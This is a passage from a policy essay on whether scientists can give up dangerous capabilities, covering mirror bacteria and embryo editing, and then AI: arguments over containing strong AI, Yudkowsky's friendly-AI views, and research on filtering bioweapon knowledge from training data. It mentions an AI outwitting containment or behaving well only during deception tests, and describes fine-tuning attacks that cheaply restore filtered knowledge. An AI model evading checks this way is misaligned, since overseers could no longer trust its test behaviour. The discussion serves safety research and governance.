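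The ban's breadth has a drawback. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the policy, reports that 40 projects halted in 2025 will stay halted for now. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Lipsitch, who had long wanted stricter oversight, said the policy could prove too lax or too strict. The flu researchers' own restrictions in 2012 were far narrower. This is some evidence for Kurzweil's view that specialists are better able to define what to give up, though these specialists also had an interest in giving up as little as possible.

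### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that any resulting child and its descendants carry the change. CRISPR made this much easier from 2012. In December 2015 an international summit in Washington concluded that it would be "irresponsible to proceed" until people could better assess the risks and there was broad agreement in society. The Genetic Literacy Project's *International CRISPR summit ends in human genome editing slow down* (2015) calls this a moratorium in effect. Scientists would not start pregnancies with edited embryos, but they could still edit embryos in the laboratory and treat patients by editing cells that don't pass on their DNA to children.

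Three years later, at the second summit, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had broken the rule. He said twin girls, Lulu and Nana, had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Several scientists abroad had known of his plans, but none made them public, so the whistle-blowing Joy had hoped for did not happen.

The summit could not punish anyone, but a Chinese court jailed He Jiankui for three years for practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. By 2025 he had left prison and resumed gene-editing research without government support, according to Foong (2025) in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing*.

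Many countries already had laws against the practice. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, a survey of policies in 96 countries, found that 75 prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with exceptions, and that none explicitly permitted it. These prohibitions are harder to enforce than a ban on making flu viruses, because an illicit pregnancy requires only a fertility clinic and a willing couple, and the child might not look any different. No other scientist has credibly claimed an edited birth since 2018, but one could have happened without anyone outside the clinic knowing.

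Abstaining from embryo editing has done patients little harm so far, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and use an unaffected one. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, cite this lack of medical need, along with unproven safety and unresolved ethical questions, as reasons to wait at least ten more years. Three gene-therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium in May 2025 and repeated the call that November, in response to what the ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) describes as commercial efforts to normalise the practice.

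The commercial pressure has continued. Stein (2026), in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, reports that Origin Genomics, a New York company, wants to show that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Such a company has good reason to try to change the law before selling anything. But if the technique becomes safer while the law stays the same, clinics will have more to gain from offering it illegally.

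### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life uses only one form of each, building its DNA from "right-handed" units and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, but scientists might eventually build one. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) puts this 10 to 30 years away.

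In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. They explained that immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and might barely respond to reversed ones. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many other predators might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria could still feed on nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images, as ordinary *E. coli* can. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections across a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

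The signers included two Nobel laureates and George Church, who had tested the disabled bacteria of the Asilomar era. Most had been sceptical at first, and some had hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves. Kate Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell before she changed course in 2023, according to Common Dreams.

This is the closest real case to the Foresight Institute's rule against wild replicators, because people in the field have ruled out something that copies itself before anybody can build it. Adamala and colleagues go further than the institute, which would have allowed a replicator that depended on an artificial "vitamin". They oppose even mirror bacteria that need a nutrient not found in nature, because such bacteria might evolve a way around the dependence, and anyone who had them could remove it fairly easily. Their argument also applies to the institute's rule. If a safe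 replicator is most of the way to an unsafe one, researchers should stop before building the safe one.

They therefore want research to stop some steps short of a living mirror cell. They think nobody should make a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell. They would let chemists go on making individual mirror molecules, which may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. They would also let biologists go on trying to build ordinary cells from non-living parts, because they judged that what this work could teach about life made it worth keeping, even though a successful method might later work for mirror cells.

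On this account, little is lost by giving up mirror bacteria. They might have been used to produce mirror molecules, but chemists can make those in other ways. In 2025, two signers of a statement against creating mirror life wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers had by then signed the statement, which opposed creating mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks.

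Official action has been slower. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, while Britain's main research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The American policy of July 2026 mentions mirror organisms in a footnote and bars federal money for creating them. It does not name mirror genomes or sets of mirror proteins, and it does not restrict purely computational design in most cases. In September 2026, Huxiu reported that no government had yet passed a law against the research.

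Work on mirror bacteria might be easier to detect than embryo editing, at least for now. Anyone building a mirror bacterium would need large quantities of unusual chemicals, and Adamala and colleagues suggest monitoring purchases of the building blocks and short strands of mirror DNA. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* notes that several companies already sell such strands, and these companies could be asked about their buyers. But a laboratory could eventually learn to make its own. There is also no clear sanction for anyone caught doing the work without American grants.

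No laboratory can yet break the central rule, but some of these biologists abandoned work they had begun, which no nanotechnologist had to do.

### When a laboratory keeps a rule

A simple condition helps to explain these cases. Let *G* be what a laboratory would gain by breaking a rule, compared with the best thing it could do lawfully. Let *d* be the chance of detection and *L* the penalty if someone detects the breach. A laboratory that cares only about its own interests will keep the rule as long as

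*G* < *d* × *L*

Suppose a university laboratory could gain an extra $200,000 in future grants by running forbidden experiments. One agency provides all its funding, $5 million over the next five years, and would withdraw everything after a breach. If the chance of detection is 20 percent, the expected penalty is $1 million, five times the gain, so the laboratory complies. It would keep complying until the chance of detection fell to 4 percent.

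Now suppose that a company's laboratory could gain $50 million by breaking the rule. It also receives $5 million, but from ten funders who give $500,000 each, and only one of them enforces the rule. With the same 20 percent chance of detection, the expected penalty is $100,000, or one five-hundredth of the gain. Even if all ten funders enforced the rule and detection were certain, the company would lose only $5 million. Deterring the company would take a much larger fine, or prison.

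The number of funders matters even when the gain is small. If the university laboratory had ten funders, as the company does, its expected penalty would be $100,000 and its gain $200,000, so it would have a reason to cheat.

American flu research after 2014 was fairly close to the first example. One government supplied much of the money, and scientists could turn to plenty of lawful flu research. Embryo editing may be moving towards the second, since private investors can fund it and parents may be willing to pay a great deal for it. With mirror bacteria, *G* is close to zero because nobody can make them and chemists have other ways to get the useful molecules. *G* will probably rise as the technology improves, so the best time to agree on penalties is before it does.

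People act on their beliefs about *d* and *L*, which may be wrong. He Jiankui intended to announce his results, so he must have known others would find out. Presumably he expected the fame to outweigh any punishment, and before 2018 nobody knew what the punishment would be. Others break rules by mistake, as Ullrich apparently did in 1977, and clearer rules do more to prevent such mistakes than heavier penalties do.

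The condition also omits conscience, which makes it too pessimistic. The flu researchers paused their work without any threat of a penalty, and Adamala gave up her mirror cell before any rule prohibited it. Conscience is most useful when people believe the danger is real. The flu researchers thought the benefits of their work outweighed its risks, and they resumed it as soon as they thought they could.

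Reputation can count as part of *L*, but how much it counts depends on the culture of the field. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, found that many community laboratories, where people do biology outside universities and companies, make a code of ethics a condition of membership. Some screen new members or require them to work in pairs. These practices make it more likely that somebody will notice a breach and increase the shame of being caught, without government involvement. Sundaram also points out that doctoral students depend heavily on their supervisors, which suggests that students may find it hard to report a breach, although they are the people best placed to notice one.

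None of this deters somebody who wants to cause a catastrophe and does not care about the penalty. Adamala and colleagues also want governance to ensure that anyone trying to create mirror bacteria faces several steps that are scientifically difficult, expensive and slow. That is why they want to stop work on complete mirror genomes, even though a genome by itself cannot infect anyone.

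## Whether the model fits strong AI

Kurzweil thought a strong AI could study the rules meant to contain it and look for a way around them, which a mirror bacterium could not do, though it might spread out of control. In 2005 he exempted strong AI from the methods he recommended for biology and nanotechnology. "Inherently there will be no absolute protection against strong AI," he wrote. People, including Kurzweil, have still written guidelines for AI developers, and several have looked back to the biologists of 1975.

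### Why Kurzweil made an exception

His main reason was that a strong AI would by definition be clever enough to get past safeguards such as the broadcast architecture, which rely on nanotechnological devices having no intelligence of their own. He thought this applied to every technical safeguard, because a greater intelligence "will always find a way to circumvent measures" devised by a lesser one.

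He also doubted that anyone could control how the technology developed. Strong AI was "emerging from many diverse efforts", and he expected it to spread through the economy and eventually into people's bodies and brains. He thought that if governments tried to control it through secret programmes, other people would work on it underground and the dangerous uses would probably dominate.

Kurzweil's alternative was an open market, in which technology advances by small steps and customers have to accept each one. He believed that machines developed in this way would take on widely shared values. He therefore wanted people to foster liberty, tolerance, and respect for knowledge and diversity in their own societies, in the hope that AI would inherit them. He wrote, "If this sounds vague, it is," and admitted that the approach was not foolproof.

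He had another reason to want strong AI despite its dangers. He expected it to end the threat from malicious nanobots by keeping defences ahead of attacks, so giving it up would have left his plan for nanotechnology without a way to end that threat.

### Barriers around a machine and rules for its builders

The argument from cleverness is about a machine that already exists. A professional guideline takes effect earlier, while people are still deciding what to build, so there is no machine yet to outwit them. If Kurzweil was right that nobody could contain a strong AI, developers would seem to have a good reason not to build one. Biologists have reasoned this way about mirror bacteria.

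Kurzweil's premise therefore counts against continuing the work behind barriers, as the biologists did after 1975, but not against relinquishment. His case against a rule for builders has to rest on development being scattered across many efforts. He had made the same point about nanotechnology, but still concluded that people could give up a narrow capability there.

Strong AI fits this model poorly because it is not very narrow. It was the long-standing goal of much of the field, and Kurzweil expected enormous benefits from it. Nanotechnologists could give up wild replicators because factories could do the same work, but he named no comparable substitute for strong AI. This is probably a better reason for his exception than anything he wrote about barriers.

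He also held AI to a stricter standard than nanotechnology. He wanted "absolute protection" from strong AI, but he supported nanotechnology guidelines that he thought a determined opponent might defeat. An AI guideline that only stopped careful developers from causing a disaster by mistake could still be worth having.

Kurzweil's claim that a greater intelligence will always find a way around the safeguards of a lesser one is too strong, because escaping also takes tools and opportunities. A brilliant prisoner may never get out of an ordinary cell. But an AI in a sealed box is not much use to anyone. People want to ask it questions and act on the answers, and every answer is a chance to influence them, so Kurzweil's argument gets stronger as the AI gets more useful.

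In his *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, objected that an AI would also have to want to get past a barrier. He thought developers could design a greater intelligence that had no wish to circumvent protective measures. Some people would build machines that broke the rules, and he wanted compliant AIs to help find and eliminate those machines. He pointed out that Kurzweil prescribed much the same remedy for engineered diseases and nanobots.

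One version of the argument from cleverness does apply to guidelines. Builders may not know whether they are keeping their promise. A nanotechnologist can tell from a design whether a device needs an artificial vitamin, but an AI developer who has promised not to build a deceptive machine has to test for deception, and a clever enough machine might behave well during the tests. This is a serious problem for any rule about an AI's motives, but much less of a problem for rules that developers can follow without knowing those motives, such as a limit on the computing power they use for training.

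### Whether a market would pass on good values

A market gives developers more reason to fix faults that their customers notice than faults that harm other people or that nobody notices until it is too late. Markets correct faults by trial and error, a method Kurzweil himself had ruled out where human survival is at stake.

Kurzweil also argued that AI would reflect our values "because it will be us". In his review, Hibbard asked who "us" meant, and suggested it would be the wealthy and powerful at first. He added that one could oppose any regulation of nuclear weapons on the same grounds, since people build and control those too. He also found it odd that Kurzweil wanted secrecy for the genome of the 1918 influenza virus but an open market for something more dangerous. These are good objections. Kurzweil gave some reason to hope that people who merged with machines would keep their values,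 but none to expect that everyone's values would count.

### Yudkowsky and the first design

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had cofounded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), agreed with Kurzweil about barriers but drew a different conclusion. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he advised designers to assume that they could not constrain an AI by force, and to avoid any solution that depended on its having limited intelligence or false beliefs. They would have to build an AI that wanted to be friendly and would keep wanting to be as it rewrote itself. By "Friendly AI" he meant AI that benefits people and does not harm them, however far it advances beyond human intelligence.

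Nobody could call back a self-improving AI, so its designers had to "get it right the first time", a phrase Kurzweil quoted. The initial design needed "zero nonrecoverable errors", which still allows errors that the AI can later correct. Yudkowsky expected programmers to pass on some of their misconceptions, and he wanted an AI that would test what they had told it and correct the mistakes.

On this view, the designers' understanding matters far more than the profession's rules. Yudkowsky used the Foresight guidelines to explain why. An inspector can check fairly easily whether a replicator's blueprint is encrypted, but could hardly check whether an AI's programmers had been rationalising when they taught it right and wrong. He compared a law requiring friendliness to one requiring modular code, which is written in self-contained parts. Programmers who didn't understand modularity would write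 code that only looked modular. He expected Congress to end up enforcing something like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which he considered unworkable.

Yudkowsky also rejected relinquishment. Joy had written that "we" should give up dangerous technologies, and Yudkowsky answered that humanity was not united enough to be a "we". He said that anyone who claimed to be able to turn the whole planet away from computing should first get it to give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

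His argument about computing power is more original. As computers improve, building an AI takes less skill because brute force can replace understanding, but making the AI friendly takes as much understanding as before. Delay therefore increases the number of groups that could build an AI without knowing how to make it safe. This weakens one of the best arguments for broad relinquishment, that halting a whole field limits how many groups can take the dangerous last step. In AI, that number could keep rising unless the halt also covered computer chips.

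Yudkowsky thought that once computing power became extremely plentiful, a project that skipped the work on friendliness would finish ahead of the others. He thought humanity might survive ten leading projects in that situation, "but not a hundred". If each project independently has a 1 percent chance of skipping the work, the chance that at least one does is about 10 percent with ten projects and 63 percent with a hundred.

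Competition also limited one of his safeguards, a "controlled ascent" in which the AI would slow down if it was improving itself faster than its programmers could check. In his illustration, it would call them after 50,000 unchecked improvements and suspend itself after 51,000. But he wanted the process to be quick, so that a less careful project could not overtake it. Developers who can use such a safeguard only while they are well ahead are likely to drop it when a rival catches up.

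He himself recommended "selective support", which means choosing the technology you want to arrive first and speeding it up. A small group can start on this without any political power. The drawback is that trying to build friendly AI first also means trying to build AI sooner, which is a bad idea if the theory of friendliness turns out to be wrong.

Yudkowsky eventually lost confidence in this plan. In 2023 he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs, with governments tracking sales of the chips they use. He still thought the first design had to be right, but he no longer expected anyone to produce one in time.

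### The 2001 guidelines on Friendly AI

*Creating Friendly AI* provided the background for a shorter document, the Singularity Institute's Guidelines on Friendly AI. The people involved had close links with nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute's 2001 notice *"Friendly AI" now open for commentary* describes Yudkowsky as a Foresight senior associate, and Drexler wrote an endorsement for the finished work.

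The two sets of guidelines were nevertheless very different. The Foresight drafters had told nanotechnologists what to leave out of their designs, while the Singularity Institute recommended what developers should put into an AI. Its recommendations dealt with how an AI should learn and revise its goals. One called for the AI to model the process that created it, so that it could judge where that process had gone wrong.

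In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) objected that the Singularity Institute had overlooked politics. Its recommendations relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without setting rigorous standards for them, so a wealthy organisation could define them to suit itself. He expected companies to build AIs that pursue profit, and governments to build AIs that pursue political and military power. He wanted an agency to monitor AI development and enforce regulations.

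Hibbard also predicted that the most dangerous AIs would run on "$5,000,000,000 computers owned by wealthy organizations", not on researchers' desktops. This was more accurate than Kurzweil's forecast of many diverse efforts, at least for the most capable systems. A fairly small number of companies now train those systems in very expensive data centres. A few large developers are easier to find and regulate than thousands of small ones, though they have much more money at stake than the biologists of 1975 had.

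In his reply, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Yudkowsky (2003) conceded that he could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless the researchers understood the problem well enough to have written them from scratch. He also did not intend the guidelines to make programmers do anything against their will. He was less worried about bad intentions than about people who would destroy the world by accident.

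If he was right, professional guidelines for AI would help very little, because rules are most useful to people who could not have worked them out themselves. In 1975 a chemist who knew nothing about infection could still follow an instruction not to pipette by mouth, but no instruction that simple would produce a friendly AI.

But this objection applies to guidelines that tell people how to build a safe machine. People need much less understanding to follow an instruction not to build a certain kind of machine. Yudkowsky and Hibbard mostly argued about how to build strong AI and who should oversee it, so neither gave much attention to the possibility of leaving out particular capabilities.

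### The 2009 panel and Kurzweil's return to the precedent

In February 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main professional societies, brought a panel of researchers to Asilomar to discuss the long-term future of AI. The organisers chose the place partly because it had hosted the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA. The resemblance was limited, since nobody had paused research beforehand and the panel wrote no binding rules.

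Most of the panel doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion, or that people would lose control of AI on a large scale. The panel recommended more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and discussed nearer-term problems such as legal responsibility for what autonomous systems do. It did not ask anyone to forgo anything, which is consistent with most members' doubts about the larger risks. The biologists, similarly, had paused only the experiments whose dangers they took seriously.

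By 2014 Kurzweil had become more hopeful about guidelines. After Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk warned that AI might threaten human civilisation, he replied in a Time article that cited the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent for keeping AI safe. He still expected human-level AI in 2029, which he thought left time to devise ethical standards. One idea "similar to the Asilomar guidelines" was to define each AI program's mission clearly and build in encrypted safeguards against unauthorised use.

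This does not quite contradict what he wrote in 2005. Encryption might stop a thief from using an AI even if nothing could stop the AI itself. But it does not address the danger that led him to make an exception for AI, and in 2005 he had remarked on how easily people got around similar protections on music files. He named no capability that developers should give up. He had changed his emphasis more than his position, since he still thought the most important task was to improve human governance and social institutions.

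He also exaggerated how well the precedent had worked, writing in Time that there had been "no significant problems, accidental or intentional" in 39 years. That leaves out the Soviet weapons programme, and the lack of accidents is weak evidence that the guidelines worked, because the research turned out not to be very dangerous.

Kurzweil took comfort that one or two billion people already had AI. Most of them were smartphone users, who had no say in the design of the systems they used.

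### How closely 1975 resembles AI

Grace made a more careful comparison in 2015 to find out whether people had ever succeeded at anything like preparing for the dangers of AI. After talking to Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell, she chose six features of AI preparation that made it look unlikely to succeed, and checked whether the biologists' efforts shared them.

| Feature | Recombinant DNA in 1975 | AI in 2015 |
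|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the danger | Considerable, but with precedents such as species introduced from other continents | Greater, since the possible outcomes included government by non-humans |
| Concern among leading scientists | Strong, though some disagreed | Weaker, and AI researchers rarely led the work on risk |
| Complexity of the prediction | High, with much speculation | Similar |
| Whether precautions were useful only if the danger was real | Mostly, apart from better laboratory hygiene | True of some precautions but not others |
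| Opportunity to learn from mistakes | Poor | Poor |
| Time until the danger | Almost none | Fifteen years or more in most cases |

Grace concluded that the two cases were fairly similar except in scientific support and timing. Three of the conference's five organisers won Nobel Prizes, one of them later that year. They also dealt with experiments that scientists could already perform. Baltimore told her that the participants spent little time on dangers more than five years away.

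Both differences have shrunk since Grace wrote, so AI now looks more like recombinant DNA on her six features. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, signed a statement in 2023 that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Companies are now building the kind of systems that people in 2015 were preparing for.

However, she chose the features to test whether early preparation for a strange new danger can work, not whether a profession can restrain itself. Self-restraint also depends on how much money the members would lose, how many of them there are and whether anyone would notice a breach. AI is worse placed than biology was in 1975 on the first two, because its researchers would lose more money and there are more of them.

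Another difference relates to Kurzweil's exception. The disabled bacteria that Church tested survived because biologists had misunderstood *E. coli*, not because the bacteria were looking for a weakness. If an AI does look for one, a barrier's record of holding for years may be less reassuring than it would be in biology, because a more capable AI could find a gap that earlier ones missed.

### The Asilomar AI Principles

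The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, held an invitation-only conference at Asilomar in January 2017. Kurzweil took part and helped form the conference's 23 principles. Gizmodo reported that they ranged from research strategy and data rights to superintelligence. According to *Research Principles* (2017), the conference adopted a principle only if at least 90 percent of attendees agreed to it.

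Most of the principles are aims, and very few would require anyone to stop doing something. For example, researchers should try to create beneficial intelligence, and teams should cooperate so that they don't cut corners on safety. One principle comes fairly close to relinquishment by calling on people to avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, but a country could build many such weapons without thinking it was in a race.

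Another principle covers AI that could rapidly improve or copy itself, the danger that had worried Joy. It allows developers to build such systems but requires strict safety and control measures, which it does not specify. The Foresight Institute's central rule, by contrast, prohibited the dangerous technology outright.

The principles mention neither the biologists' rules nor the Foresight guidelines. The conference had the same location and general form as the 1975 meeting, but it did not match specific precautions to specific experiments as that meeting did.

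The voting rule probably helps explain why the principles require so little. At a meeting of 100 people, any eleven could block a principle, so one that would have cost a few companies a lot of money had little chance of passing. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the biologists of 1975 accepted real restrictions almost unanimously. They had already stopped their experiments and needed an agreement before they could resume, whereas AI developers in 2017 could go straight back to work whatever they decided.

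In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training anything more powerful. The letter cited one of the 2017 principles, that people should plan for advanced AI with care and resources equal to its importance. This moratorium did require a sacrifice, but a fairly narrow one, since work on less powerful systems could continue.

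More than 30,000 people signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training. None of the leading companies stopped training because of it, although several made their own safety promises that year. Most of the signers had no such work to pause, whereas the scientists who asked for a pause in 1974 were among those who would have to observe it.

### Who was in the room

*Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) argues that the Future of Life Institute copied some of the worst features of the 1975 process. The public could watch the talks and read the principles, but had no say in the agenda or the text. Prominent critics of the harm AI already does, such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, were neither at the conference nor among the signatories.

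They also argue that the process served the industry. Publicly funded scientists led the original conference, whereas many of the people behind the 2017 one had a financial interest in AI. Berg had warned in 2008 that scientists from public institutions needed to work out regulation with the public early, because "it will simply be too late" once corporate scientists dominate a field.

The history Blue and Hogan recount gives this some weight. In 2000, many of the original organisers attended a meeting to consider whether their approach still suited new technologies. The attendees decided it did not, partly because opinion about biotechnology had become too polarised for consensus and partly because scientists now had commercial conflicts of interest. Both problems apply to AI.

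Some of Blue and Hogan's other claims are weaker. They say the principles promote longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future should be a major moral priority, and distract people from present harms. But only five of the 23 principles are listed under longer-term issues, and others cover privacy, legal responsibility and sharing the benefits of AI. Their criticism that the principles are vague is stronger. For instance, the principle on personal data covers data that people generate but not data that others collect about them. They also say that more than 1,000 people attended the meeting, which seems to be about ten times too high, though a smaller meeting would strengthen their complaint about exclusion.

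The 2023 letter is the best reply to the charge of serving industry. An organisation working for AI companies would hardly have asked them to stop their most valuable work. The letter also called for new regulators and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not quickly agree to one. In the 1970s, by contrast, leading biologists openly hoped that their own rules would prevent legislation. Industry was present in 2017, but developers have to be involved in any code they are supposed to follow voluntarily.

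This answers the criticism of the organisers' motives better than the criticism of the result. Companies could still endorse the 2017 principles without giving anything up, then cite them as a sign of responsibility. A meeting with fewer developers might have produced stricter rules, but developers would have been less likely to follow them unless a government required it.

The reply does not settle the complaint about the public either. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018, which gave them some democratic backing. But the legislators approved a text that others had already written, which is close to what Blue and Hogan object to. There is some evidence that ordinary people could have helped write it. After months of hearings, the largely lay review board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recommended letting recombinant DNA research go ahead under rules slightly stricter than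 the NIH's.

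## Whether a dangerous capability can be separated from the rest of an AI system

The people who signed the 2023 letter drew their line at a model's overall power, not at any particular thing it could do. Fine-grained relinquishment needs a narrower target. A capability is a good candidate if it does well on three tests:

- Naming: people can describe the capability precisely enough for a developer to know whether a planned system would have it.
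- Detection: somebody can find out whether a finished system has it, preferably before anyone uses the system.
- Omission: developers can leave it out, and keep it out, at a tolerable cost in useful abilities.

The Foresight Institute's rule against wild replicators does well on all three, at least in theory, because engineers could check a blueprint against it and factories would remove the need for such machines. AI developers have no blueprint to check, because nobody designs a language model's abilities one by one. How much this matters varies a good deal among biological weapons knowledge, finding software flaws and autonomous replication.

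### Filtering out dangerous biology

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Developers run a vast amount of text through the model and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make it better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Afterwards they train it to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. If they publish the parameters, which makes it an open-weight model, anyone can remove the refusals by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little more on text they choose.

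Developers can filter training data by deleting text about a dangerous subject before pretraining, so that the model has nothing to learn it from. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology text that might help someone make a weapon.

The team used one language model to pick out distinctive terms from 24,453 documents on risky biology, then searched all their training data for those terms. More than 91 percent of the training documents contained too few of the terms to be flagged. For most of the training, the team removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the total. For the last stage, they also tried running the flagged documents through a classifier, a small model trained partly on examples labelled by experts. Nearly half of the flagged documents passed this second check and were kept, so the keyword search alone was presumably removing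 a lot of harmless biology.

The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with filtering and some without. On the harder form of a test of weapons-related biology, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their abilities in unrelated subjects did not noticeably suffer. The filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing as the training.

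The filtered models also resisted tampering. They still lagged behind the unfiltered model after the researchers fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

O'Brien and colleagues used an existing set of fairly harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous biology, rather than trying to settle which biology is too dangerous to teach. They had to repair the set because anyone who always picked the longest of the four answers would have scored 46 percent. The central topics in dangerous biology are easy enough to name, but others overlap with ordinary medicine and vaccine research.

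Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medicine from models' training data while keeping the neighbouring subject of biology, by deleting individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was about as bad at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Deleting whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing. The models' scores on biology questions did not noticeably fall.

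In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi actively suppressed the unwanted knowledge as well as filtering it out. They alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. To bring a one-billion-parameter model up to the level of one trained on unfiltered text, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

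### What filtering fails to stop

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well. The researchers could block this with a second technique, which scrambles a model's processing of unwanted subjects after pretraining, but none of their defences withstood fine-tuning and a helpful passage together. They point out that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model. This is only partly reassuring, because a novice may easily find a technical paper and still need help understanding it.

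Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on tendencies. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or to try to comply with a harmful request. If they are right, developers can filter out some knowledge of virology but probably not a tendency to deceive.

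Putting the knowledge back is cheap for anyone who has the right text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one of the attacks in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues had conceded that 10,000 training steps is not very much, and put more hope in the scarcity of good text. The public question sets and documents they used had cost over $200,000 to produce. An attacker without a suitable collection might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find an expert to help.

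Maiwald and colleagues studied a case where the data is not scarce. Protein language models learn from protein sequences instead of words. Biologists use them to design new proteins, and somebody might use them to help design a pathogen. The developers of two well-known biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, had already left many viruses out of the training data. To measure the effect of such exclusions, Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins.

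Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins but left them almost exactly as good at other proteins. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models' predictions of mutation effects improved 36 percent as much as the unfiltered models' on viral proteins, and 99 percent as much on other proteins. However, one family of viruses accounted for most of the losses.

This separation did not last, because fine-tuning on viral sequences, which are mostly public, restored the lost performance for under $80 of computing, even in the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself, and that people may also need to control access to the models or the data.

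### The trial with 153 novices

Leaving biological knowledge out of an AI system makes people safer only if the knowledge would have helped somebody do harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of this. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with harmless materials and without instruction.

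The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. These were Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4 series. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available only in August, near the end of the study.

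Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the other group (6.6 percent). The AI group got further, however, with more people reaching 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

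So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers calculated that it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is decent evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but much weaker evidence about late-2026 models.

Other evidence is more worrying. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes a study in which non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions for recovering a virus, compared with those using the internet alone. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* adds that the institute's internal studies found novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. These results may conflict less than they seem to, since AI could help greatly with planning but only modestly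 with work that depends on manual skill.

The trial also shows why dangerous capabilities are hard to detect. A developer can easily check whether a model answers virology questions, but people worry about what a novice could do with the model, and testing that took eight weeks and a fully equipped laboratory. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results, the developers had released newer models.

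### Finding flaws in software

With software, the naming test is the main obstacle. Defenders search for flaws in the same way attackers do, though they mean to fix them rather than exploit them. A rule could instead forbid writing programs that exploit flaws, but defenders write these too, to prove that a flaw is real and to check that a fix works. That leaves a rule against breaking into a computer without its owner's permission, which is a use of the skill rather than the skill itself and is already illegal in most countries.

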